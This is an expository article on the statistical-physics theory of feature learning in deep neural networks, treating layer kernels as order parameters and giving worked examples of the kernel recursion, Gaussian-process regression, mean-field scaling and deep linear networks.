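# Layer-wise kernels as order parameters for feature learning in deep networks, and when a fluctuating kernel may be replaced by its mean

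## Networks, kernels and the infinite-width limit

A deep neural network passes an input, such as an image, through a stack of layers to produce an output, such as a label. Training adjusts the weights that connect the layers, often millions of them, until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired values, called targets. Theorists would like to predict the outcome without tracking every weight. One approach, which physicists have developed mostly since 2021, describes each layer by its *kernel*, a table of how similarly the layer responds to each pair of inputs.

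In this theory the kernels are the network's *order parameters*, a term from statistical physics for collective quantities that summarise a large system. The theory rests on the claims that layers influence one another only through their kernels, and that in a wide network each kernel fluctuates so little that its mean can replace it. If both hold, a problem about millions of weights reduces to equations for one kernel per layer. These equations are meant to capture *feature learning*, which here means any change in the hidden layers' kernels that depends on the targets.

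The theory grew out of an older, simpler case, the infinitely wide network, where a short calculation gives the kernels and no feature learning occurs.

### The network

Take a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives a signal from every neuron in the layer below. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. There are $L$ hidden layers with $N$ neurons each, and $N$ is the *width*. Neuron $i$ of the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and neuron $i$ of each later hidden layer does the same with the signals from below:

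$$h_i^{(1)}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}W_{ik}^{(1)}x_k,\qquad h_i^{(l)}(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}W_{ij}^{(l)}\,\phi\big(h_j^{(l-1)}(x)\big),\quad l=2,\dots,L.$$

The sum $h$ is the neuron's *pre-activation*. The neuron applies a fixed non-linear function $\phi$, the activation function, and passes the resulting *activation* $\phi(h)$ up to the next layer. A common choice of $\phi$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The examples below use the error function, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, because its kernel has a simple formula. The *readout* weights $a$ combine the activations of the top hidden layer into one number, $f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\phi(h_j^{(L)}(x))$. The training set has $P$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_P$ with targets $y_1,\dots,y_P$.

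Before training, the weights are independent draws from Gaussian distributions with mean zero. The variance is $1/d$ in the first layer and $1/N$ in the layers above and, for now, in the readout. A neuron adds up $N$ random terms, so each must have a variance of order $1/N$ for the sum to stay moderate in size however wide the layer becomes.

### A kernel with numbers in it

Consider three inputs with four entries each: $x_1=(1,1,1,1)$, $x_2=(1,1,1,-1)$ and $x_3=(-1,-1,1,-1)$. The simplest kernel multiplies two inputs entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by $d=4$. For $x_1$ and $x_2$ this gives $(1+1+1-1)/4=0.5$. All nine pairs together make the table

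$$K^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&-0.5\\0.5&1&0\\-0.5&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each input has similarity 1 with itself. The similarity is positive but below 1 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, negative for $x_1$ and $x_3$, and zero for $x_2$ and $x_3$. With $P$ inputs, the table has $P$ rows and $P$ columns.

This particular table is also the covariance of the first layer's pre-activations. If one draws the random weights many times and records a neuron's response to $x_1$ and to $x_2$, the average product of the two responses is 0.5. The *pre-activation kernel* $K^{(l)}$ extends this to every layer: it is the covariance of the pre-activations of layer $l$ on pairs of inputs. Its companion, the *activation kernel*, averages the products of the activations over the neurons of a single network:

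$$Q^{(l)}(x,x')=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi\big(h_j^{(l)}(x)\big)\,\phi\big(h_j^{(l)}(x')\big).$$

### Taking the width to infinity

The calculation goes up the network one layer at a time. In the first layer, $h_i^{(1)}(x)$ is a fixed linear combination of Gaussian weights, so it is Gaussian at any width. Different neurons use different weights, so they are independent. For a pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$, each neuron's two values follow the same two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, with covariance $K^{(1)}(x,x')=x\cdot x'/d$.

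In the second layer, $h_i^{(2)}(x)$ is a sum over the $N$ neurons below, and its terms are independent, have mean zero and are individually tiny. The central limit theorem applies to such a sum: as $N$ grows, the pair $h_i^{(2)}(x),h_i^{(2)}(x')$ becomes jointly Gaussian, whatever the shape of $\phi$. Only the covariance remains to be found. Because the weights are independent with variance $1/N$, the double sum over neurons collapses to a single one,

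$$\big\langle h_i^{(2)}(x)\,h_i^{(2)}(x')\big\rangle=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big\langle\phi(h_j^{(1)}(x))\,\phi(h_j^{(1)}(x'))\big\rangle,$$

and since all $N$ terms are equal, the right-hand side is the average for one neuron. Two neurons of the second layer are uncorrelated, which for Gaussian variables means independent. The second layer is now in the same position as the first, with a new covariance, and the argument repeats. The result is the kernel recursion

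$$K^{(l+1)}(x,x')=\big\langle\phi(u)\,\phi(v)\big\rangle,\qquad (u,v)\ \text{Gaussian with the covariance that}\ K^{(l)}\ \text{gives for}\ x,x'.$$

If each pre-activation includes an added random constant (a bias) of variance $\sigma_b^2$, and the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, the right-hand side becomes $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\langle\phi(u)\phi(v)\rangle$. Huang and Deng (2026) state it in this form in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

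Another way to see this step is to fix the first layer's activations and let only the second layer's weights vary. The second layer's pre-activations are then exactly Gaussian even at finite width, with covariance $Q^{(1)}$. Finite-width complications arise only because $Q^{(1)}$ varies from one random network to the next. Since $Q^{(1)}$ is an average over $N$ independent neurons, this variation vanishes as $N$ grows, and in the limit $K^{(l+1)}=Q^{(l)}$.

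Radford Neal studied the infinite-width limit of networks with one hidden layer in the 1990s. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, soon found closed formulas for the covariance and noted that, oddly, an infinite network can be easier to compute with than a finite one. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) extended the limit to deep networks by taking the layers to infinite width one at a time, starting with the lowest. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) drew attention to that order of limits, since all the layers of a real network have finite width at once. The 2017 paper also contains a derivation that does not depend on the order.

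For the error function the average over $u$ and $v$ has an exact answer, the arcsine formula:

$$K^{(l+1)}(x,x')=\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{2K^{(l)}(x,x')}{\sqrt{1+2K^{(l)}(x,x)}\,\sqrt{1+2K^{(l)}(x',x')}}.$$

Applied to the three inputs above, it gives:

| Pair of inputs | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| any input with itself | 1 | 0.465 | 0.320 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.216 | 0.144 |
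| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | −0.5 | −0.216 | −0.144 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All entries shrink with depth because the error function flattens large values. The correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ (their similarity divided by each input's similarity with itself) drops much more slowly, from 0.5 to 0.466 and then 0.450. The calculation so far uses no targets or training.

### Predicting with a kernel

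An infinitely wide random network defines a random function whose values on any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and the covariance that the recursion gives for the output. This distribution over functions is called the *neural network Gaussian process* (NNGP).

To learn from data in this setting means to keep the random functions that agree with the training examples and discard the others. Suppose each target equals the function's value plus Gaussian noise of variance $T$. Write $K$ for the output kernel on the $P$ training inputs, $k$ for the list of $P$ similarities between a new input $x_*$ and the training inputs, and $I$ for the identity matrix. The functions that survive, weighted by how well they fit, are again Gaussian, and at $x_*$ they have

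$$\text{mean}=k^{\top}(K+TI)^{-1}y,\qquad \text{variance}=K(x_*,x_*)-k^{\top}(K+TI)^{-1}k.$$

This is *Gaussian process regression*. The mean is a sum over the training examples, where each contributes its similarity to $x_*$ times a coefficient determined by the training set.

For a network with one hidden layer, the output kernel is the second-layer column of the table. We train on $x_1$ with target $+1$ and $x_3$ with target $-1$, at $T=0.01$, and predict the output at $x_2$. The target vector $(1,-1)$ is an eigenvector of $K+TI$ with eigenvalue $0.465+0.216+0.01=0.691$, so the coefficients are $\pm1/0.691=\pm1.447$. The similarities of $x_2$ to the two training inputs are 0.216 and 0, so the predicted mean is $0.216\times1.447\approx0.31$, with a standard deviation of about 0.58. The prediction leans slightly towards $+1$ because $x_2$ resembles $x_1$.

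The mean on the training inputs is also the list of values $f$ that minimises $\frac{1}{2T}\sum_\mu(f_\mu-y_\mu)^2+\frac12 f^{\top}K^{-1}f$. The first term penalises misfit. The second is, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the probability that random weights produce $f$, so it is larger for functions that random networks rarely produce. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (Ringel, Rubin et al., 2025) uses this to explain why a large surplus of weights need not make a network overfit. Most weight settings that fit the data produce functions that are common among random networks, and very few produce erratic functions that pass through the training points.

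### Noisy training as Bayesian sampling

Nobody trains a network by drawing random ones and discarding the failures. A particular form of gradient descent has the same result, though. Collect all the weights in a list $\theta$, let the weight $\theta_\alpha$ have variance $\sigma_\alpha^2$ before training, and define the loss

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac12\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\big(f_\theta(x_\mu)-y_\mu\big)^2+\frac T2\sum_\alpha\frac{\theta_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2}.$$

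The second term is *weight decay*, a pull of every weight towards zero. Now let the weights slide down the gradient of $\mathcal L$ while random noise of strength $T$ kicks them about:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)+\sqrt{2T}\,\xi(t),$$

where $\xi$ is Gaussian noise without any memory. Physicists call this *Langevin dynamics*, and $T$ is its temperature. If $p(\theta)$ is the density of a large population of such networks, the gradient carries a current $-p\,\nabla\mathcal L$ and the noise spreads the population with a current $-T\,\nabla p$. The two cancel everywhere when

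$$p(\theta)\propto e^{-\mathcal L(\theta)/T}=\prod_\alpha e^{-\theta_\alpha^2/2\sigma_\alpha^2}\;\times\;\prod_{\mu}e^{-(f_\theta(x_\mu)-y_\mu)^2/2T}.$$

The first product is the distribution of the untrained weights. The second is the probability of the targets given the weights, if the targets have noise of variance $T$. By Bayes' rule, their normalised product is the *posterior*, the distribution of the weights given the data. A network trained for long enough under this training rule is therefore a random draw from the posterior, and at infinite width the average and spread of many such networks follow the regression formulas above.

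With variances of $1/N$, the weight decay has strength $TN$, which grows with the width. Ringel and colleagues point out that it still constrains the function rather little, because $N$ weights of size $1/\sqrt N$ that all act in the same direction add up to order $\sqrt N$.

Ringel and colleagues report good support for the assumption that the outputs and pre-activations reach equilibrium. They also report that the theory agrees with networks trained for a reasonable time, provided that each step uses the whole training set and a small learning rate. Ordinary training uses small random batches instead. Huang and Deng stress that the resulting noise varies with the weights and the data and is stronger in some directions than in others, so an equilibrium of this form need not exist. The Bayesian results hold for an idealised training rule, and extending them to ordinary training is an extra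 step. Training without noise or weight decay also leads to a regression formula at infinite width, but with a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel.

### The hidden layers stay as they were

The recursion describes untrained networks, and it contains the inputs and the activation function but not the targets. At infinite width with a fixed number of examples, the posterior has the same kernels.

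For one hidden layer the reason is a matter of counting. The activation kernel $Q$ of a random network is an average over $N$ independent neurons, so the probability that it takes a value away from its mean falls off exponentially in $N$, as $e^{-N\gamma(Q)}$, where $\gamma$ is zero at the mean and positive elsewhere. Given $Q$, the outputs are Gaussian with covariance $Q$, and the noisy targets are Gaussian with covariance $Q+TI$. Bayes' rule then gives

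$$p(Q\,|\,y)\propto\exp\Big(-N\gamma(Q)-\tfrac12\,y^{\top}(Q+TI)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\ln\det(Q+TI)\Big).$$

The targets appear only in the middle term. That term and the logarithm are of order $P$, while the first term is of order $N$. With $P$ fixed and $N\to\infty$, the first term dominates, and the kernel after training equals the kernel before. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Lecture notes* and conclude that only the readout weights learn in this limit. Ringel and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a deeper network by averaging over the weights from the bottom up, though they add that the lower weights may pick up some trace of the data that affects neither the layers above nor the prediction.

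In the worked example, swapping the targets of $x_1$ and $x_3$ changes the prediction at $x_2$ from 0.31 to −0.31 but does not change any entry in the table.

The cost of a frozen kernel shows up in an exercise from the same lecture notes. Suppose two classes have equally many training examples, with targets $+1$ and $-1$. Every input has similarity 1 with itself, $s$ with other members of its class and $r$ with members of the other class. The regression formula then predicts, for a new member of the first class,

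$$\frac{\tfrac P2(s-r)}{1-s+T+\tfrac P2(s-r)}.$$

If $s=r$, the prediction is zero however many examples there are. With $s=0.3$, $r=0.2$ and $T=0.1$, ten examples give a prediction of 0.38 and a hundred give 0.86. If the hidden layers could rearrange themselves so that $s$ rose to 0.7, ten examples would also give 0.86. Adapting the kernel to the task can therefore cut the data needed by a factor of ten in this example, but the infinite-width limit rules out such adaptation. Ringel and colleagues note that the best performance usually occurs at a finite width.

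Either of two changes makes the kernels depend on the targets again. The first lets $P$ grow in proportion to $N$ (the proportional limit), so that the terms in the exponent are of comparable size. The second keeps $P$ fixed and changes the size of the output.

### Standard and mean-field scaling

The readout weights can be given variance $1/(\chi N)$ instead of $1/N$. Setting $\chi=1$ gives *standard scaling*, in which the untrained output is of order one. Setting $\chi>1$ gives *mean-field scaling*, and $\chi$ may grow in proportion to the width. Huang and Deng define mean-field scaling with $\chi=N$, so that the readout weights have size $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$. In the one-layer example at width 1000, the untrained output has a typical size of 0.68 in standard scaling and 0.02 in mean-field scaling with $\chi=N$.

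The output kernel shrinks by the factor $\chi$, from $Q$ to $Q/\chi$, and the temperature must fall by the same factor for the network still to fit targets of order one. The two changes cancel in the regression formula for the mean, so with a frozen kernel the scaling would not affect the average prediction. But they do not cancel in the exponent of $p(Q\,|\,y)$, where the term with the targets becomes $-\tfrac{\chi}{2}\,y^{\top}(Q+TI)^{-1}y$, with $T$ the temperature before the reduction. When $\chi$ is proportional to $N$, this term stays of the same order as $N\gamma(Q)$ even at a fixed number of examples. The output is initially far too small, and the posterior now favors changes in the hidden layers that make the kernel larger along the direction of the targets, because they reduce the size of this term.

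Calculations for deep networks agree. *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning in Some CNNs* (2021) treats a readout variance of small order $\epsilon$ (the counterpart of $1/\chi$) and finds that lowering $\epsilon$ strengthens feature learning. In *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024), scaling down only the output of a network with three hidden layers strengthened adaptation in all three kernels. The paper's explanation is that a smaller output leaves a larger error, and the error signal travels back through every layer.

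### What an order parameter is

A fridge magnet contains an enormous number of atoms, each a tiny magnet that can point one way or another. Their average direction, called the magnetisation, is enough to predict whether the magnet will hold up a shopping list. It is close to one when the atoms line up and zero when they point in random directions, as they do once the magnet is hot enough. Physicists call such a number an order parameter, which Helias and colleagues describe as an observable that characterises the state of the system.

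The magnetisation $m$ is more than a summary of the atoms because it obeys an equation of its own. In the simplest model, each atom responds only to the average pull $Jm$ of all the others, where $J$ is the strength of the coupling. At temperature $T$, its average direction is then $\tanh(Jm/T)$. Since the average direction of the atoms is also $m$, we get $m=\tanh(Jm/T)$, one equation for one unknown that doesn't involve the individual atoms.

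For neural networks, the proposal is that kernels play the role of $m$ and neurons the role of atoms. The term "order parameter" is now common in the field. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) uses it for the kernels that evolve during gradient descent, and *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls the kernels of the posterior "high-dimensional" order parameters. A magnet has one order parameter, but a kernel on $P$ inputs has $P(P+1)/2$ separate entries. For example, a network that takes images of 784 pixels and has three hidden layers of width 1000 has about 2.8 million weights. With 100 training examples, its three kernels hold about 15,000 numbers. With 1000 examples they hold 1.5 million, which is more than half the number of weights. At that size, the advantage of the kernels must be that they vary little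 between trained networks, because each entry is an average over a thousand neurons, while individual weights differ freely.

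## Which kernel describes a layer

A trained layer has several kernels, and papers often write $K$ for whichever one they need. Training can leave one of these kernels unchanged while changing another in the same network.

### Activations, gradients and the tangent kernel

The pre-activation kernel $K^{(l)}$ and the activation kernel $Q^{(l)}$ compare two inputs by how the neurons of layer $l$ respond to them, before and after the activation function. One can also compare the inputs by how strongly the output depends on those neurons. If the pre-activation of neuron $i$ rises by a tiny amount, the output changes by $\partial f/\partial h_i^{(l)}$ times that amount. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for gradients, computes these $N$ derivatives from the top layer down. Their inner product at two inputs is the *gradient kernel*:

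$$G^{(l)}(x,x')=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial h_i^{(l)}(x)}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial h_i^{(l)}(x')}.$$

Training moves the weights, so predicting its effect requires derivatives with respect to them. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, write each weight as $w/\sqrt N$, where $w$ has variance one. For a weight from neuron $j$ of layer $l$ to neuron $i$ of layer $l+1$, the derivative of the output is then

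$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{ij}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i^{(l+1)}}\,\phi\big(h_j^{(l)}\big).$$

Multiply this expression at $x$ by the same expression at $x'$ and sum over $i$ and $j$. The double sum splits into a sum over $i$, which is $G^{(l+1)}$, times a sum over $j$, which is $Q^{(l)}$. Adding up all the layers gives the neural tangent kernel:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_{l=0}^{L}G^{(l+1)}(x,x')\,Q^{(l)}(x,x').$$

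Here $Q^{(0)}(x,x')=x\cdot x'/d$ is the kernel of the raw inputs, and $G^{(L+1)}=1$ because the derivative of the output with respect to itself is one. If all weights follow gradient flow on the squared error, without noise or weight decay, the output at any input $x$ changes at the rate $\sum_\mu\Theta(x,x_\mu)\,(y_\mu-f(x_\mu))$. Each training example changes the prediction in proportion to its remaining error and its tangent-kernel similarity to $x$.

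In the earlier example, with three inputs and one hidden layer of error-function neurons at infinite width, the gradient kernel is the average of $\phi'(u)\phi'(v)$ over the Gaussian pair from the kernel recursion.

| Pair of inputs | $Q^{(0)}$ | $Q^{(1)}$ | $G^{(1)}$ | $\Theta=Q^{(1)}+G^{(1)}Q^{(0)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any input with itself | 1 | 0.465 | 0.569 | 1.034 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.216 | 0.450 | 0.441 |
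| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | −0.5 | −0.216 | 0.450 | −0.441 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.424 | 0 |

At infinite width, the regression formula uses $Q^{(L)}$ for Bayesian inference and $\Theta$ for gradient descent. In both cases the network acts as a linear model with fixed features (*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, 2021). The features are the top layer's activations for Bayesian inference and the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight for gradient descent. If the network fits the targets $+1$ at $x_1$ and $-1$ at $x_3$ exactly, the mean prediction at $x_2$ is 0.318 with $Q^{(1)}$ and 0.299 with $\Theta$.

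### The end of training and the path to it

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the two kernels as complementary, with the Gaussian-process kernel giving the distribution of functions before training and the tangent kernel giving their evolution under gradient descent. The equilibrium theories have no tangent kernel among their order parameters because they concern the posterior, whose formula contains no derivative with respect to a weight.

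Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021) accordingly use $K$ and $Q$ for each layer as the order parameters in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning*, and call them the pre-kernel and post-kernel. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* uses the activation kernels and a conjugate kernel for each. Gradient kernels also become order parameters when a theory has to follow the path of training. Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory, for example, tracks activation and gradient kernels at every pair of training times.

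Gradient kernels and conjugate kernels are easy to confuse because both are computed from the output down through the layers. At infinite width the gradient kernel obeys $G^{(l)}=G^{(l+1)}\langle\phi'(u)\phi'(v)\rangle$, and the conjugate kernel obeys almost the same rule, with an extra term for each input paired with itself. At the output, the gradient kernel starts from one and initially has no information about the targets, whereas the conjugate kernel starts from the mismatch between the products of targets $y_\mu y_\nu$ and the output kernel.

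The tangent kernel $\Theta$ appears in an equilibrium theory if one first approximates the output as linear in small displacements of all the weights from a fixed starting point. Gaussian displacements then produce Gaussian outputs whose covariance is the inner product of the gradients, which is $\Theta$. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* recovers the tangent kernel as a special case in this way.

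When the hidden layers learn, the kernel in the regression formula still depends on the training rule. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) studied infinitely wide networks in mean-field scaling in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*. The formula uses the top layer's activation kernel, after it has adapted to the data, for noisy training at equilibrium, and the adapted tangent kernel for noiseless gradient descent with weight decay.

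The weight-decay result has a short explanation for ReLU networks without biases. With decay strength $\lambda$, the weights stop moving when $\lambda\theta=\sum_\mu(y_\mu-f(x_\mu))\nabla f(x_\mu)$. Take the inner product of both sides with $\nabla f(x)$. Multiplying all the weights by a factor $c$ multiplies the output by $c^{L+1}$, so the left side becomes $\lambda(L+1)f(x)$, and

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\lambda(L+1)}\sum_\mu\big(y_\mu-f(x_\mu)\big)\,\Theta(x,x_\mu).$$

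The trained network therefore predicts by weighing its training examples with its own final tangent kernel. The argument fails without weight decay ($\lambda=0$). Lauditi and colleagues trained a network of width 5000 on 300 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, and the adapted tangent kernel matched the test predictions only with weight decay.

### One network, the average network and the effective kernel

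Even "the activation kernel of the top layer" is ambiguous after training, because it can mean three different tables.

The *empirical kernel* is computed from one trained network. For each pair of the $P$ inputs, it is the product of a neuron's two activations, averaged over the layer's $N$ neurons. Another network trained on the same data gives a somewhat different kernel. If a network's hidden weights stay fixed and only its readout weights vary, the regression formula with that network's empirical kernel is exact.

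The *averaged kernel* is the mean of the empirical kernels over many trained networks, that is, over the posterior.

The *effective kernel* is defined as the kernel that makes the regression formula give the correct mean and variance of the outputs over the population of trained networks. It cannot be measured directly from the activations.

*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* calls empirical and effective kernels "conceptually distinct" and finds that they coincide only in the infinite-width Gaussian-process limit. One reason they differ is that the regression formula contains the inverse of the kernel, and the average of an inverse is not the inverse of the average. If a kernel with a single entry is 0.5 in half of the networks and 1.5 in the rest, its average is 1, but the average of its inverse is 1.33. With $P$ inputs, small fluctuations in many entries add up.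 For networks of width $N$ with $\phi(h)=h$ and $P<N$, Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, found that the average inverse kernel of layer $l$ is $(1-P/N)^{-l}$ times its infinite-width value. At width 1000 with 500 inputs, this factor is 2 in the first hidden layer and 8 in the third.

If the effective kernel is defined by its predictions, the empirical, averaged and effective kernels can also coincide outside the Gaussian-process limit. In the limit that Lauditi and colleagues study, $P$ stays fixed while the width grows, and every trained network ends up with the same adapted kernel. Differences between the three kernels come from fluctuations, and here there are none, so they agree even though training has changed them all.

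Different kernels can also give identical predictions. In the worked example, we can add $y_\mu y_\nu$ to each entry of $Q^{(1)}$ for the two training inputs, and extend the change to a new input by using its predicted output in place of its target. The similarity of $x_1$ and $x_3$ then drops from −0.216 to −1.216 and their self-similarity rises from 0.465 to 1.465, so the two classes look almost like opposites. But the prediction at $x_2$ is still 0.318, with the same variance. If a network fits its targets exactly, we cannot tell from its outputs alone whether its kernel has acquired this kind of structure.

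### The deep linear network as a test case

A network with $\phi(h)=h$ can only compute linear functions of its input, but its output is a product of weight matrices, so the weights still interact during learning. The great advantage is that both the averaged and the effective kernels have exact expressions. With weights of variance $1/N$, $L$ hidden layers and an exact fit to the targets, Li and Sompolinsky obtain

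$$\langle Q^{(l)}\rangle=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)^{l}Q^{(0)}+\frac{m_l}{N}\,yy^{\top},\qquad m_l=u^{-L}\big(1+u+\dots+u^{l-1}\big).$$

The number $u$ comes from the scale-factor theory of the effective kernel and depends on $P/N$ and on how the targets relate to the inputs. The first term is the infinite-width kernel, apart from a factor very close to one. The second term contains the targets, and each of its entries is of order $1/N$. To leading order, the averaged kernel of every layer is therefore the same as without learning, because a layer has $N^2$ weights, each with its own Gaussian prior, while the data impose only $P$ constraints, and $P$ is of order $N$.

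The effective kernel is $u^LQ^{(0)}$. When the fit is exact, the factor $u^L$ cancels from the mean prediction, so the mean stays at its infinite-width value, but the variance is $u^L$ times its infinite-width value.

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of width 1000, there are 500 examples, and the input kernel has 1 on its diagonal. Suppose also that the target vector is an eigenvector of this kernel with eigenvalue 0.25, so the inputs vary relatively little along the direction that matters for the task. The theory gives $u\approx1.69$. The averaged kernel differs from the input kernel by about 0.0006 in a typical entry, but the networks' predictions have 1.69 times the infinite-width variance.

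The extra variance comes from differences between networks. Within one network, the readout weights contribute only half the infinite-width variance, because the data already determine them along 500 of the 1000 directions in activation space. The other 1.19 comes from the spread of the mean predictions, since each network has its own empirical kernel. The averaged kernel does not capture that spread.

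The hidden layer learned more than a change of 0.0006 per kernel entry suggests. The changes have the same pattern of signs as the products of targets, so they add up along the target direction. The averaged kernel's eigenvalue in that direction, which is the most relevant one, more than doubles, from 0.25 to 0.55.

Li and Sompolinsky made this structure visible in simulations by using weights with small variance, which shrinks the infinite-width term relative to the correction. They trained linear networks with three hidden layers and six outputs on four classes of handwritten digits, grouped into two pairs. The task-dependent part of the averaged kernel showed blocks for the digits and for the pairs. This part grew from layer to layer, while the division into single digits became less pronounced.

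Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, found the same pattern in a non-linear network with one hidden layer. In their theory, training changes each entry of the averaged activation kernel by an amount of order $1/N$, even when $P$ grows in proportion to $N$. They then looked at the squared distance between the centres of the two classes in activation space,

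$$\langle D^2\rangle=\frac{4N}{P^2}\,y^{\top}\langle Q^{(1)}\rangle\,y,$$

which adds up all $P^2$ entries with matching signs and so turns the tiny corrections into a finite shift. On 1000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles, the predicted distance peaks at an intermediate training temperature. Random labels nearly remove the peak, and it disappears as the width goes to infinity. Corti and colleagues conclude that feature learning in this regime shows up in the hidden layer and not in the mean prediction.

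*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* studies a network with four hidden ReLU layers of width 4000 in mean-field scaling, trained on 1000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes. The empirical kernel of the last layer had a strong block for each class. The theory's effective kernel was the untrained kernel times 0.119. It had no blocks, yet it predicted the test error well. The paper states that its effective kernel describes the outputs, not the representation in each layer. Measuring what a hidden layer has learned therefore requires a different quantity.

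### The gap between K and Q

Comparing a layer's pre-activation kernel $K^{(l)}$ with the activation kernel $Q^{(l-1)}$ of the layer below isolates what layer $l$ has learned. If layer $l$'s weights are random, the two kernels agree up to chance variation, so a systematic difference means that the data have shaped those weights. Comparing the layer's kernel before and after training doesn't isolate the layer, because the kernel also changes when earlier layers learn. For example, if the first hidden layer learns to separate two classes, the second layer's kernel will separate them too, even if the second layer's weights remain random.

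Equations from Seroussi and colleagues show where the difference comes from. They are simplest when the top hidden layer is linear and the readout weights have variance $1/N$. Write $K$ for $K^{(L)}$, $Q$ for $Q^{(L-1)}$ and $\delta=(y-\bar f)/T$ for the remaining training errors divided by the temperature, where $\bar f$ is the mean output. Then

$$K^{-1}=Q^{-1}-\frac1N\Big(\delta\delta^{\top}-(K+TI)^{-1}\Big).$$

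The term $\delta\delta^{\top}$ makes $K^{-1}$ smaller, and hence $K$ larger, along the direction of the errors. The layer becomes more responsive exactly where the network still misses its targets. If $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $Q$ and one ignores the last term, which is usually minor, $K$ exceeds $Q$ in that direction by the factor

$$D=\frac{1}{1-s},\qquad s=\frac1N\,\delta^{\top}Q\,\delta,$$

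and does not differ from it in any other. The number $s$ is the feature-learning scale. At $s=0.1$ the gap is 11 per cent, and at $s=0.5$ the kernel doubles along $\delta$. Since the errors themselves depend on $K$, the equations have to be solved together. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) calls this pattern Gaussian feature learning: the pre-activations stay Gaussian, but their covariance is the kernel from below, amplified by a factor $D$ along one feature.

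The size of the gap can also be measured by how improbable it is under the prior. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* shows that in linear networks, the prior's penalty for a change of kernel is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how different two distributions are) between the Gaussian distributions of adjacent layers. If the kernel is amplified by $D$ along one direction, the penalty is $\frac12(D-1-\ln D)$ per neuron. In the linear example above, the eigenvalue along the targets grew by a factor of 2.2, which gives a penalty of 0.20 per neuron. A random layer of 1000 neurons would show such a change along that particular direction with a probability of about $e^{-200}$.

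The direction has to be chosen in advance, though. In an untrained layer of width 1000, the ratio of $K$ to $Q$ along a fixed direction varies by about 4.5 per cent between networks. But with 500 examples, random-matrix theory predicts that the ratio will reach about 2.9 in some direction by chance, which is more than the real effect in the example. The largest eigenvalue of the gap in a single network is therefore poor evidence of learning. Averaging over many networks, or testing a direction that the task singles out, gives better evidence.

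Seroussi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same weights to many patches of the input. A second network of the same kind, the teacher, generated the targets. After training, the first-layer weights had a variance of 0.254 along the teacher's weight vector and 0.039 on average along random directions. The prior variance is the same in every direction, so the 6.5-fold difference is due to the data.

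They suggest measuring this "feature-learning-load" layer by layer in practical networks. Reusing a layer with a small load for another task might bring little benefit, and removing a channel that overlaps strongly with the leading direction of the gap might do harm. They did not test these proposals. The measure also cannot show how a feature is distributed across neurons, because a kernel is an average over them. A few neurons that respond strongly to one feature can produce the same $K$ as a whole layer that responds to it slightly more than before.

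## Why the layers interact only through their kernels

Saying that layers interact only through their kernels means that the details a kernel averages away, such as which neuron responds to which input, do not affect the layers above. For networks with Gaussian weights, a short argument proves this at any width.

### One layer, given the layer below

Hold the activations of layer $l-1$ fixed on all $P$ training inputs and draw the weights of layer $l$ at random. As in the infinite-width calculation, the pre-activations are then sums of Gaussian weights with fixed coefficients, so they are exactly Gaussian with covariance $Q^{(l-1)}$, and different neurons are independent. If the vector $h_i$ lists the pre-activations of neuron $i$ on the $P$ inputs,

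$$p\big(h_1,\dots,h_N\,|\,\text{activations below}\big)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal N\big(h_i;\,0,\,Q^{(l-1)}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal N(h;0,Q)$ is the density of a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance $Q$. The right-hand side depends on the activations of the lower layers only through $Q^{(l-1)}$.

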